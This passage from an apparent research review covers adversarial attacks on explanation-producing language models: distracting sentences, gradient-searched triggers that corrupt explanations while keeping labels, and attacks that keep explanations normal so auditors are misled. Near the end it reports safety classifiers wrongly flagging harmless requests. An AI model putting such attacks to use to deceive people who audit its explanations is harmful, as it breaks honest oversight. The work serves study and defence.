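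Sampling zeros and ones would block the gradients that training needs, so Paranjape and colleagues use a smooth approximation during training. At test time, the model ranks the parts and keeps the top fraction π, regardless of how much of the input is irrelevant.

The loss has no term for attacks. It rewards the explainer for selecting text that looks informative about the label, which an attacker can write. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) adds that losses of this kind give the explainer little guidance once it has found most of the rationale, because further relevant words barely improve the prediction.

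Selection also lowers accuracy somewhat on clean inputs. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Paranjape and colleagues' model scored 84.7, against 89.5 for a BERT model that used the whole text. When they trained it with human rationales for a quarter of the examples, it scored 88.8.

### How well selection resists distracting text

Chen and colleagues tested whether selection protects the label, using five datasets. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. In SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a paragraph and is scored on word overlap with the right answer. In the Beer and Hotel datasets, it classifies reviews as positive or negative about the beer's appearance or the hotel's cleanliness. The explainers selected whole sentences in the first three datasets and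 single words in the reviews.

The researchers added three kinds of text, at test time only: a random string of words, a sentence from Wikipedia, and an adversarial sentence that resembled the task but left the right answer unchanged. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the adversarial sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". For the reviews, it expressed the opposite opinion about something irrelevant, such as "My car is very filthy" in a favourable hotel review.

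They compared two selecting models with a BERT classifier that reads the full input. The first, which they call VIB, uses the information-bottleneck loss. The second, SPECTRA, scores the parts of the input and then solves an optimisation problem to find the best selection within a fixed budget, with no random sampling. Both use one BERT for the explainer and another for the predictor, so they are twice as large as the baseline. Because the encoders match the baseline's, this comparison is still fairer than most of those in Koulakos and colleagues' study.

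Adding random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only 1 or 2 points, including the baseline's, so selection had little damage to prevent. The adversarial sentences did much more damage. The table gives each model's score before and after this attack, with the published drop in brackets. Each score after the attack is the average of two tests, one with the sentence at the beginning of the text and one with it at the end.

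| Dataset | Full-input BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) |

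Chen and colleagues conclude from the drops that selecting models are generally more robust on four of the five datasets. On Beer, the baseline does worse after the attack than a model that always gives the more common answer, which would score 68.9, while both selecting models stay close to 90.

VIB and SPECTRA have an advantage on fewer datasets when they are compared by score after the attack instead of by drop. VIB clearly beats the baseline on FEVER and Beer, and is ahead by less than a point on MultiRC. On SQuAD it loses fewer points but still ends up below the baseline, because it was 10 points behind before the attack. SPECTRA has a clear lead only on Beer, and on FEVER it finishes behind the baseline despite its smaller drop. As with the two-stage pipelines, a small drop can partly reflect a model that was weaker before the attack.

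#### Why selection failed on hotel reviews

On Hotel, selection made the models much less robust than the baseline. SPECTRA scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues traced the failure to the adjectives in the added sentences. VIB's explainer selected the adjective 98.5% of the time when they inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", but 50% of the time when they used "old" and "new" instead. In beer reviews, the explainer selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

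The loss rewards the explainer for selecting text that helps predict the label. "Dirty" is one of the best clues to a low cleanliness rating, so an explainer that has learned to find such clues will select it even when it describes a car. The predictor then receives "dirty" with little of the surrounding text that could show what the word refers to. In a full-input model, the misleading sentence is a smaller share of the input, and the model can weigh it against the rest of the review.

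The adjectives do not fully explain the difference between the two datasets, since "looks horrible" is also about appearance. Beer reviewers may describe appearance in more specific terms, such as "murky" or "copper", and the explainer may have learned to look for those. Changing the object from tea to a carpet ("The carpet looks really ugly") doubled VIB's loss on Beer to 10.7 points, while the baseline lost 32.2. So VIB gives considerable protection on Beer, but how much depends on the wording.

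Robustness also depends on where the attack sentence appears. On SQuAD, VIB fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the attack came at the beginning of the paragraph, but only to 72.1 when it came at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a bias about where the relevant text usually is. SQuAD is also a difficult case for selection because the explainer has to keep 70% of the sentences and so can exclude little. The researchers based this budget on the average length of rationales in the development data.

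### Agreement with people, and capture of the attack

Chen and colleagues used two measures to examine what the explainers selected. Gold rationale F1 (GR) measures agreement with a rationale that people marked. It combines precision, *P*, the share of the selected text that people also marked, with recall, *R*, the share of the marked text that the model selected:

GR = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Attack capture rate (AR) is the share of the text added by the attack that the explainer selects, averaged over all inputs. Unlike GR, which measures explanation quality, AR measures only this specific mistake.

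The two measures make it possible to test whether better explanations improve robustness. Chen and colleagues trained VIB-sup, a version of VIB with an extra loss term that rewards the explainer for selecting what people had marked. Its explanations agreed better with people's, and GR on clean inputs rose from 36.9 to 50.6 on FEVER and from 15.8 to 36.1 on MultiRC. But VIB-sup also selected more of the attack, with an AR of 58.7 on MultiRC, against 35.8 for VIB. Its scores fell further than VIB's under attack on all three datasets that allowed the comparison: by 8.8 points against 5.2 on FEVER, 5.0 against 1.8 on MultiRC, and 30.0 against 20.6 on SQuAD.

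Human rationales thus made the models less robust as measured by the drop in score under attack, but did much less harm to the scores after the attack. VIB-sup was 2.4 to 9.4 points more accurate than VIB before the attack, which mostly cancelled this lead. After the attack, VIB-sup scored 81.4 on FEVER and VIB scored 82.6, while on MultiRC and SQuAD the two models scored within 0.1 points of each other. A developer who chose VIB-sup for its better explanations would therefore lose little, but would gain no protection against the attack.

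A breakdown of the FEVER results shows where VIB-sup lost its advantage. Chen and colleagues put the adversarial sentence at the start of each passage and sorted the cases by what the explainer selected.

| Explainer selected | VIB: share of cases | VIB: accuracy | VIB-sup: share of cases | VIB-sup: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without the attack | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Evidence and the attack | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
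| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | under 1% | 68.0 |
| The attack without the evidence | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |

The problem with VIB-sup is its explainer, which selects the attack 88% of the time, compared with 56% for VIB. Its predictor is slightly more accurate than VIB's in each of the three rows that contain more than a few VIB-sup cases. The explainer learned from human rationales to find the evidence, which it selects in 88% of cases, but in most of those it also selects the attack. Even VIB selects the attack more often than a random choice of sentences would, since its budget on FEVER is only 40%.

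The breakdown shows that the explainer can select both the evidence and the attack, so a good score for finding evidence is a poor guide to whether the model will exclude a distraction. It does not prove that excluding the attack raises accuracy, because the explainer may be most likely to select correctly on examples that are easy to label anyway.

AR can also be misleadingly low when explainers select single words. An explainer that selects only "filthy" from "My car is filthy" has captured a quarter of the sentence but all of the harmful content. VIB's accuracy collapse on Hotel was the worst failure in the study, but its AR there was only 18.4, and its agreement with people barely changed, going from 23.5 to 22.6.

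### Teaching the explainer to ignore distractions

If the problem is that the explainer selects irrelevant text, training it to exclude such text should help. Chen and colleagues tried this with a method they call augmented rationale training, which inserts two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and adds a loss term that penalises the explainer for selecting them. The method does not require knowing how the attacker will write the distracting sentence.

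VIB's loss on FEVER shrank from 5.2 points to 0.6, and VIB-sup's from 8.8 to 3.9. VIB's explainer selected the evidence and excluded the attack in 65% of cases, up from 32%, and VIB-sup's did so in 64%, up from 11%. Surprisingly, Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the passage helped the explainers exclude sentences written to resemble the claim. The gains on MultiRC were smaller, at 1.5 points for VIB and 0.4 for VIB-sup.

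Chen and colleagues also gave this training to a full-input model that learns to mark a rationale but predicts the label from the whole text. On FEVER, its loss of accuracy under attack only fell from 14.8 points to 13.1, a much smaller improvement than the selecting models made. On MultiRC, its loss shrank by 3.0 points, more than that of either selecting model, but mostly because its accuracy on clean inputs fell by 2.2 points. Its accuracy under attack rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 for VIB and 2.0 for VIB-sup. These results, especially the one on FEVER, suggest that removing irrelevant sentences before predicting contributes to robustness. The researchers did not report the method's effect on Hotel, where the models needed help most and where training with unrelated Wikipedia sentences might not teach an explainer to ignore the word "dirty".

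Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, trained explainers on examples that contained distracting sentences, which they wrote using a similar method. For the claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000", for example, they added the sentence "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." They included attacked copies of the training examples in the training data and taught the explainer either to keep everything except the attack or to select only what people had marked. The table gives their results for BERT on FEVER.

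| Model and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Attack text selected | Other text selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input, ordinary training | 88.2 | 78.9 | – | – |
| Full-input, trained on attacked examples | 88.5 | 84.8 | – | – |
| Selecting, human rationales only | 88.0 | 76.7 | 66.7% | 17.8% |
| Selecting, trained to drop only the attack | 87.1 | 87.7 | 0.2% | 96.7% |
| Selecting, attacked examples and human rationales | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0.5% | 24.4% |

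Training the explainer on human rationales alone did not protect the model here either. Across MultiRC and FEVER, explainers trained this way selected between 60.0% and 92.4% of the attack text and no more than 17.8% of the other text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues offer a convincing reason. People mark the sentences most closely related to the question, and this attack produces sentences that resemble the question, so an explainer that has learned to imitate people tends to select the attack text.

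The explainer that learned to drop only the attack made the model robust, but it keeps nearly 97% of the ordinary text, so its selections show a reader which sentence was excluded and almost nothing about why the model predicted the label. The model that also learned from human rationales selected much less text and did equally well on FEVER. On MultiRC, the human rationales raised BERT's score under attack by 3.2 points but lowered that of RoBERTa, a stronger encoder, by 2.6 points. Robustness to this attack depended on excluding the attack sentence, and the quality of the rest of the selection as an explanation made little consistent difference.

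This supports part of Koulakos and colleagues' claim that low-quality explanations can be enough. But the explainer has to be very good at one task, recognising the attack, and these explainers were trained on the attack they later faced. They still worked fairly well when people had rewritten the added sentences. On SQuAD, BERT scored 83.1 under attack, compared with 80.4 for a full-input model trained on attacked examples. The researchers did not test unfamiliar types of attack, and they note that their method would need substantial changes to handle attacks that delete or replace words.

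### Changing the explanation while the label stays the same

All these attacks are designed to change the label. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces UAT2E, an attack designed to change the explanation while keeping the label the same. If it succeeds, a user receives a correct answer with a senseless justification, which could undermine trust in the model.

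UAT2E searches for a trigger, a fixed string of words that has this effect when inserted into any input from a dataset. The search looks for the trigger *a* that maximises

(change in the selection) − β · (change in the prediction)

averaged over many inputs, with β set to 0.9. The attacker needs full access to the network. The program starts with a meaningless string and uses the network's gradients to work out in which direction each word's vector should move. It then tries the 15 words nearest to that point, keeps the best one and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds. In the main experiments, the researchers inserted five words at each of five positions. One resulting phrase was "yet coincidentally first as given".

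The attack has two versions. The non-target version is designed to stop the explainer from selecting the words it selected before, and the target version is designed to make it select only the trigger. Zhang, Kong and colleagues ran 200 tests, combining these versions with five selecting models, five datasets, two encoders, and training with or without human rationales. They treated predictions as broadly unchanged if accuracy changed by no more than 5 points.

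For SPECTRA on beer reviews, they compared UAT2E with Chen and colleagues' hand-written sentences:

| Measure | UAT2E | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.67 → 91.13 | 91.07 → 76.92 |
| Agreement with people (GR) | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Attack text selected (AR) | 51.13 | 14.91 |
| Originally selected words still selected | 58.48 | 83.29 |

UAT2E cut the explanations' agreement with people by almost a third but hardly changed accuracy, while the hand-written sentences lowered accuracy by 14 points and hardly changed the explanations. Stability in either the explanation or the label is therefore no sign of stability in the other. The 14-point drop is also larger than the 5.7-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured for SPECTRA on Beer, which suggests that the robustness of these models depends a good deal on their training.

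The labels may have survived partly because the explainer kept most of the useful words. Under UAT2E, it still selected 83% of the words that both it and the human annotators had originally chosen. Much of the damage came from meaningless additions and from the loss of words that people had not marked. For another model, Zhang, Kong and colleagues report that the explainer favoured commas, full stops or other meaningless words in 57.0% of the affected beer reviews. The predictor does use such a selection, since it receives nothing else, but the selection gives a reader no reason for the label.

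Explainers that used a better encoder (BERT) or were trained on human rationales agreed with people more closely before the attack, but they tended to select meaningless words and trigger words more often under attack. The researchers suggest that these explainers give the attack more accurate gradients, which help it find effective triggers.

#### Training for robust labels did not protect the explanations

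Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, argued that a model with helpful explanations should resist attacks better. They built a system that combines adversarial training (training on attacked examples) with more precise rationale extraction, and it reduced the attack success rate by up to 69%. Adversarial training alone may have caused this reduction, so the result does not show that better explanations were responsible.

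Zhang, Kong and colleagues used the adversarial data from that project to test the reverse relationship. They trained a basic selecting model on film reviews and on MultiRC, with and without the attacked examples, then attacked each version with UAT2E. Adversarial training did not noticeably protect the explanations. For one of the encoders, the attack damaged the explanations for film reviews more after this training than before. The test covers only one model design and two datasets, but the result is consistent with how such training works. It rewards a correct label on altered text, and many different selections by the explainer can lead to that label.

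UAT2E is a demanding test, and people can easily notice its triggers. An attacker without access to the network can reuse triggers found on another model, but the researchers found that these work less well. They also found that triggers near the end of a document did the most damage on film reviews and MultiRC, whereas Chen and colleagues found attacks at the beginning more harmful on FEVER and SQuAD. The UAT2E researchers wrote that their result agrees with that of Chen and colleagues, but the studies agree only that position matters, probably because each dataset tends to have its evidence in a particular place.

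*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes the opposite kind of attack, on models that classify time series such as heart recordings. The attack forces the model to output a label of the attacker's choice while the explanation continues to match the original class. An auditor who trusted the label because the explanation looked normal would be misled. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for training that targets labels and explanations together. On two datasets where all six comparison methods fell below 10% accuracy under attack, its method kept 55.66% and 42.40%, and explanation quality stayed high overall. However, the model does not select part of its input, so it is unclear whether this training would work for selectors.

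### Cues that the selection itself creates

Recent work on models that select part of the input has focused on making them select text that is truly relevant to the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that the explainer can introduce spurious cues even when the data contain none. For example, if the explainer happens to select a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, the predictor can learn to infer the label from the punctuation. Training then rewards the explainer for continuing to select punctuation this way.

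To show how easily a predictor can learn from such patterns, the researchers trained an explainer to select about 10% of each beer review, without training it to find relevant words. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor that had learned from full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor also failed to maintain its 95% accuracy on new reviews.

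Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which selects words from the unaltered review to make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor learns to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary selecting model, but after the new training it succeeded about 50% of the time, as guessing would. When the model selected about 10% of each review, agreement between its explanations and people's on beer appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8, and its accuracy rose from 79.7 to 82.8. The researchers used one random seed for all the text experiments, but agreement improved over the basic model in all nine beer settings they tried.

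In this case, explanation quality and one form of robustness improved together because both depended on stopping the predictor from using meaningless words. This robustness concerns poor selections from a normal review, so the 50% figure is not comparable with success rates for attacks that alter the text.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses "robust" in yet another sense. It describes a selector that helps estimate causal effects from text. The estimates stayed stable when the rule for converting the selector's weights into a fixed choice of words changed, but this check did not include adversarial text.

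Liu and colleagues did not insert distracting sentences into their reviews either. Their method trains the predictor to disregard words unrelated to the label, such as punctuation. "Filthy" does indicate a bad hotel review, so a sentence about a filthy car might still mislead a selector trained this way.

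## Training one model to write an explanation with its label

Two-stage pipelines and selecting models both withhold some or all of the input from the predictor. A single network that writes an explanation and a label has access to the full input, so any gain in robustness must have another cause.

Three groups of researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Each group compared models trained on labels alone with models trained on labels and explanations. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, concluded that explanations make models rely much less on spurious cues. Ross and colleagues found that explanations helped modestly with little training data and often hurt with more. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves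 Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, reported large gains on several difficult test sets.

| Study | What the model writes first | Model sizes (parameters) | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues | The explanation | 110 million to 175 billion | 1,000, in some tests 4,000 |
| Ross and colleagues | The label | 140 to 774 million | 1,000 to 100,000 for NLI |
| Kavumba and colleagues | The label | 60 million to 11 billion | A third of e-SNLI and of ANLI, an adversarial dataset |

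### What the order of the output rules out

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on the input and on what the model has already written. Call the input *x*, the explanation *e* and the label *y*. A model that explains first chooses them with the probability

*p*(*e* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

and a label-first model with the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*)

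In the second formula, *e* plays no part in the choice of *y*, so any gain in robustness must come from training.

A label-first model learns by reducing −log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*), and both terms depend on the same weights. Learning to write that a man leaning over a truck is touching it may teach the network to compare the two sentences, and it can then use that comparison to predict the label.

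When a model explains first, a gain could come from the training, the written explanation or both. Training the same model to explain before the label and, separately, after it would help to distinguish these effects. Ludan and colleagues compared their model only with models that wrote no explanation. They describe the explanations only as a training signal and do not claim that they are faithful.

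When the explanation comes first, a mistake in it can also lead to a wrong label. Ross and colleagues put the label first because earlier work had found that fine-tuned models perform better that way. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) reports the same for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's text. Explaining first can work better when a model is prompted without fine-tuning. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), the language model Qwen scored 22 to 67 points lower on mathematics and reasoning problems when it had to answer before reasoning. Those problems need intermediate steps, but many sentence pairs in natural language inference probably don't. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show which order is more robust.

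### Resisting a planted cue

Ludan and colleagues controlled which cue a model could learn. They used four tasks with two possible labels each: judging whether a claim is true (CREAK), whether a premise entails a hypothesis (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE) and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC). They planted each cue without altering any text, by picking 500 training examples that had both the first label and a certain feature, and 500 that had neither. The feature therefore predicts the label perfectly in the training set, but not in the test set of 500 ordinary examples.

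Every task used the same four cues: an input longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters that a program had made by grouping the inputs by meaning. People would have trouble noticing the cluster cue.

The researchers measured how much accuracy a model lost when they trained it on the skewed set instead of an ordinary one, and how strongly its predictions correlated with the cue. The correlation is 1 if the model follows the cue and 0 if its predictions are unrelated to it. The table shows the results for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four cues. In each cell, the first figure is for training on labels alone and the second is for training with explanations.

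| Task | Accuracy, no planted cue | Accuracy, planted cue | Drop in accuracy | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 / 95.6 | 91.9 / 91.7 | 5.1 / 3.9 | 0.140 / 0.095 |
| CREAK | 84.2 / 85.0 | 69.1 / 79.1 | 15.1 / 6.0 | 0.540 / 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 / 89.2 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 20.3 / 4.9 | 0.494 / 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0 / 75.0 | 67.9 / 70.4 | 11.2 / 4.7 | 0.363 / 0.161 |

On e-SNLI, explanations reduced the damage by about three quarters. The last SBIC figure is doubtful because the four correlations it is based on average 0.287, but the overall pattern does not depend on it.

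When there was no planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on ComVE, 2.4 on e-SNLI and 4.0 on SBIC, and raised it by 0.8 on CREAK. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss in accuracy depends on how much a model would otherwise rely on the cue. On ComVE, Davinci hardly used the cues even without explanations, so it had little to gain from them and did 0.2 points worse with them.

A perfect cue is an extreme case, so the researchers also planted weaker versions of the cluster cue in e-SNLI. When the correlation between cue and label was 0.2 or 0.6, training on labels alone gave better accuracy, by 4.6 and 3.0 points. Training with explanations gave better accuracy by 2.8 points at a correlation of 0.8 and by 18.4 at 1.0. Most cues in real datasets are far from perfect, so the method has less practical value than the main table suggests. For the perfect cluster cue, this test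 gives accuracies of 61.4 without explanations and 79.8 with them, while the main results give 70.6 and 89.2 for what appears to be the same setting. Differences of a few points between single training runs are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

The method also failed on the cue in the paper's opening example. In that example, usernames such as "@AnonymousCookie" appear only in offensive training posts, and a model trained with explanations correctly labels a harmless post containing one as not offensive. In the full test, both models' predictions closely followed the "@" sign, with correlations of 0.991 without explanations and 0.915 with them. Accuracy was 42.6% without explanations and 38.3% with them, both worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a single symbol is unusually easy to pick up. Explanations did help with another cue made for one dataset, words for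 women and girls in e-SNLI premises, where they raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%.

Writing the explanation first does not guarantee that the model reasons before it decides. One of the printed CREAK explanations begins "This is true", and another begins "False". These opening words already determine the label, as can happen in a two-stage pipeline. Explanations that the researchers had shuffled among examples with the same label also brought a gain, though a smaller one, which suggests that training accounts for part of the benefit.

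#### Small models and a misleading measure

Ludan and colleagues' tables only partly support their conclusion that larger models benefit more from explanations. Averaged over the four tasks and four shared cues, explanations raised accuracy by 1.8 points for Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, 5.1 for Babbage, 8.4 for Curie (13 billion parameters) and 6.3 for Davinci (175 billion). Davinci gained less than Curie partly because it resisted some cues well without explanations.

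Ada showed the largest apparent gain in robustness from training with explanations, but mostly because that training made it less accurate even without planted cues. On ComVE, the cues lowered Ada's accuracy by 29.9 points when it trained on labels alone and by 1.3 points when it trained with explanations. But training with explanations had already reduced its accuracy without cues from 79.2% to 52.4%. With cues, the two versions scored 49.4% and 51.2%, both close to guessing. Attack success rates can likewise make a weak two-stage pipeline look more robust than it is.

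BART-base, with about 110 million parameters, had even more trouble. When Ludan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 e-SNLI examples without a planted cue, its accuracy was 85.6% with labels alone and 46.2% with explanations. Ross and colleagues also trained it on 1,000 e-SNLI examples but put the label first, and explanations changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 75.4%. Ludan and colleagues' label-only score is higher because their version of the task has two labels instead of three. The two studies also trained their models for different lengths of time, but we would expect a difference this large if small models write poor explanations and then rely on them to choose the label, since a label-first model can write equally poor explanations without harming the label.

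### Cues that occur naturally

Planted cues allow a controlled experiment, but developers usually face cues they did not create. Ross and colleagues studied such naturally occurring cues in natural language inference and in a multiple-choice test of common sense. They trained base and large versions of BART and T5 and medium and large versions of GPT-2. Each explained example appeared twice in the training data, once with its label alone and once with the label followed by an explanation. They used five random seeds for natural language inference and ten for the common-sense test, training over 700 models in all.

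For natural language inference, they used four kinds of test. SNLI-Hard contains the SNLI test pairs that an earlier classifier mislabelled when given only the hypothesis. A second subset contains pairs in which cue words such as "sleeping" appear without their usual label. Counterfactual test sets contain pairs that people edited to change the correct label. The fourth, HANS, checks whether a model predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is built from the premise's words. For example, "The boy near the dog slept" does not entail "The dog slept", even though it ends with those words.

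With 1,000 training examples, explanations helped most BART and GPT-2 models a little. BART-large gained 1.8 points on the counterfactual pairs, 1.6 on SNLI-Hard, 2.0 on the pairs with misleading cue words and 0.4 on HANS. With more data, the advantage tended to disappear or reverse. Explanations then made all the BART and GPT-2 models except BART-large worse on SNLI-Hard and on the misleading cue words, and widened the gap between their scores on easy and hard pairs. T5 only partly followed this pattern. Explanations lowered its HANS score at every amount of data, but with 5,000 or more examples they narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs for T5-large.

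Larger models usually benefited more or suffered less than smaller ones in the same family, but size made no noticeable difference across families. Results for the common-sense questions were weaker and less consistent, and most gains were no larger than their standard errors. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more when the data contain more cues that a model should not rely on. They counted 3,496 words and other features tied to a label in the SNLI training data, but only 43 in the common-sense data.

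#### Large gains on harder test sets

Kavumba and colleagues also put the label first, but in a sentence. A typical output is "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse." They trained six models on a third of e-SNLI (about 180,000 pairs) and a third of ANLI. People wrote ANLI's examples in three rounds, trying to fool a model each time. Between rounds, the developers trained a stronger model on the examples that had fooled the previous one.

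The table gives accuracy for three of the six models, first with labels alone and then with explanations. In the three parts of HANS, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order ("overlap"), copies an unbroken run of them ("subsequence") or copies a complete phrase or clause ("constituent").

| Test set | BART-large (400 million) | T5-3B (3 billion) | T0 (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
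| SNLI-Hard | 81.5 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 89.7 | 83.0 → 84.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 64.9 → 65.9 | 74.9 → 81.8 | 69.6 → 75.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 44.4 → 57.1 | 58.9 → 72.5 | 53.7 → 60.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 46.5 → 59.6 | 57.9 → 74.8 | 55.0 → 59.9 |
| Counterfactual, edited premise | 66.1 → 77.3 | 69.6 → 83.0 | 66.5 → 69.2 |
| Counterfactual, edited hypothesis | 85.3 → 87.4 | 88.9 → 93.5 | 87.9 → 87.4 |
| HANS, overlap | 85.0 → 90.2 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 97.9 → 95.9 |
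| HANS, subsequence | 27.3 → 63.7 | 46.3 → 30.3 | 20.5 → 37.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 22.4 → 63.8 | 38.6 → 17.1 | 24.3 → 53.9 |

T5-3B's gain of 13.4 points on edited premises is good evidence that it made better use of the premise, because a model that answers from the hypothesis alone cannot respond to those edits. The ANLI results come from difficult examples like those the models had trained on, so they show less about unfamiliar data. On HANS, T5-3B lost 16.0 and 21.5 points on two of the three parts and ended well below the 50% expected from guessing, while BART-large improved greatly. Explanations therefore did not stop T5-3B from relying on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, and Kavumba and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ.

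#### The hypothesis-only test

Kavumba and colleagues also repeated a standard check for cues, in which the model receives the hypothesis without the premise. Without the premise, a model can only beat chance (33.3%) by using cues. T0 reached 63.7% accuracy when trained on labels alone and 33.1% when also trained to write explanations. The researchers conclude that the model trained to write explanations did not learn to use cues.

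The label-first model may instead have failed to learn the task. The cue words were still in the hypotheses and training still rewarded correct labels, so the model had no obvious reason to ignore them. But writing a correct explanation without the premise is very hard, as Camburu and colleagues had found, and the explanation makes up most of the text the model has to learn. In another test by Kavumba and colleagues, T0 had to write random words after the label, and its accuracy on complete pairs fell to 0%. Training on text that a model cannot predict can evidently ruin its labels, and the score of 33.1% could be a milder case of the same failure.

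Their other evidence about cues is even weaker. They computed how strongly each hypothesis word is associated with each label in the training data, and report that the association of "frowning" with contradiction falls from about 0.1 to about zero when the output includes an explanation. But adding explanations does not change which hypotheses have which labels, so "frowning" still predicts contradiction just as well. The calculation describes the format of the training data and does not measure what the model learned.

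### Why the results conflict

The strength of the cues can account for much of the difference between Ludan and colleagues' results and those of Ross and colleagues. Ludan and colleagues found large gains when the cues predicted the label perfectly or nearly so. SNLI has thousands of cues, but each is imperfect. When Ludan and colleagues weakened their planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy there too.

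Cue strength may also explain why more data had opposite effects. With four times as many examples and a perfect present-tense cue, Davinci's accuracy on SBIC fell from 78.6% to 65.4% when it trained on labels alone, but stayed at about 77% with explanations. More examples of a perfect cue only teach the model to rely on it. In contrast, a larger sample of ordinary data contains more exceptions to each cue, so a model can learn from labels alone that the cue is unreliable, and explanations help less. The comparison is not entirely fair because Ludan and colleagues cut costs by training on the larger sets for fewer passes and at a different learning rate.

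The conflict between the two label-first studies is harder to resolve, because neither output order nor model size can explain it. Both studies tested BART-base on SNLI-Hard after training on large amounts of e-SNLI. Training with explanations lowered the model's score in the study by Ross and colleagues and raised it from 78.1% to 84.3% in the study by Kavumba and colleagues.

The two groups trained their comparison models differently, which may matter more. Ross and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every setting and allowed up to 50 passes through the data. Kavumba and colleagues allowed three, and some of their label-only models did surprisingly badly. When they trained BART-large on 20,000 e-SNLI pairs with labels alone, it averaged 88.6% with one wording of the question and 59.1% with another. Ross and colleagues got 84.6% from the same model with labels alone and only 1,000 pairs.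 When Kavumba and colleagues added explanations, BART-large scored at least 93% with every wording. Some of the reported gain could therefore come from more reliable training rather than any specific resistance to cues. That gain would still be useful to a developer, but longer or better-tuned training on labels might produce it without explanations.

The output format and the mix of training data may also have contributed. Starting the output with "yes" or "no" raised T0's accuracy by 1.2 points without an explanation and 0.7 points with one, far too little to explain the largest gains. Kavumba and colleagues also trained on ANLI, where only some examples have explanations. For examples without one, they changed the question from "Is this true and why?" to "Is this true?", so the wording indicated which examples had explanations. If those examples differ from the rest in difficulty or in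 their mix of labels, the wording could have helped the model during training.

### Newer results on unfamiliar data

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran a more carefully controlled test of label-first training in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. Using 29,095 requests, they trained versions of a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether a user's request to a language model is safe. Some versions learned to write only a verdict, and others learned to follow it with a one-sentence reason. An 8-billion-parameter model that had seen the correct verdicts wrote the reasons for the training data.

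The researchers trained the classifiers with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the network, and with LoRA, which freezes those weights and trains small matrices added to the network. They tested the classifiers on new requests from the original dataset and on three collections from other sources. The first three rows of the table show balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe requests. The last row shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the classifier wrongly flagged.

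| Test | LoRA: verdict only → with reason | Full fine-tuning: verdict only → with reason |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from the original dataset | 78.7 → 82.7 | 81.3 → 82.6 |
| Synthetic requests, many with disguised intent (WildJailbreak) | 55.7 → 69.0 | 57.7 → 68.7 |
| Real requests from users (ToxicChat) | 76.8 → 84.5 | 77.8 → 86.3 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged (OR-Bench) | 66.0 → 29.1 | 45.7 → 34.2 |

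Balanced accuracy improved more on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, even though the reason came after the verdict and could not affect it. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms and also caught more of the harmful requests, so the drop in false alarms did not come from flagging less overall. A fixed sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy on the original dataset, so the benefit there did not come merely from a longer output.

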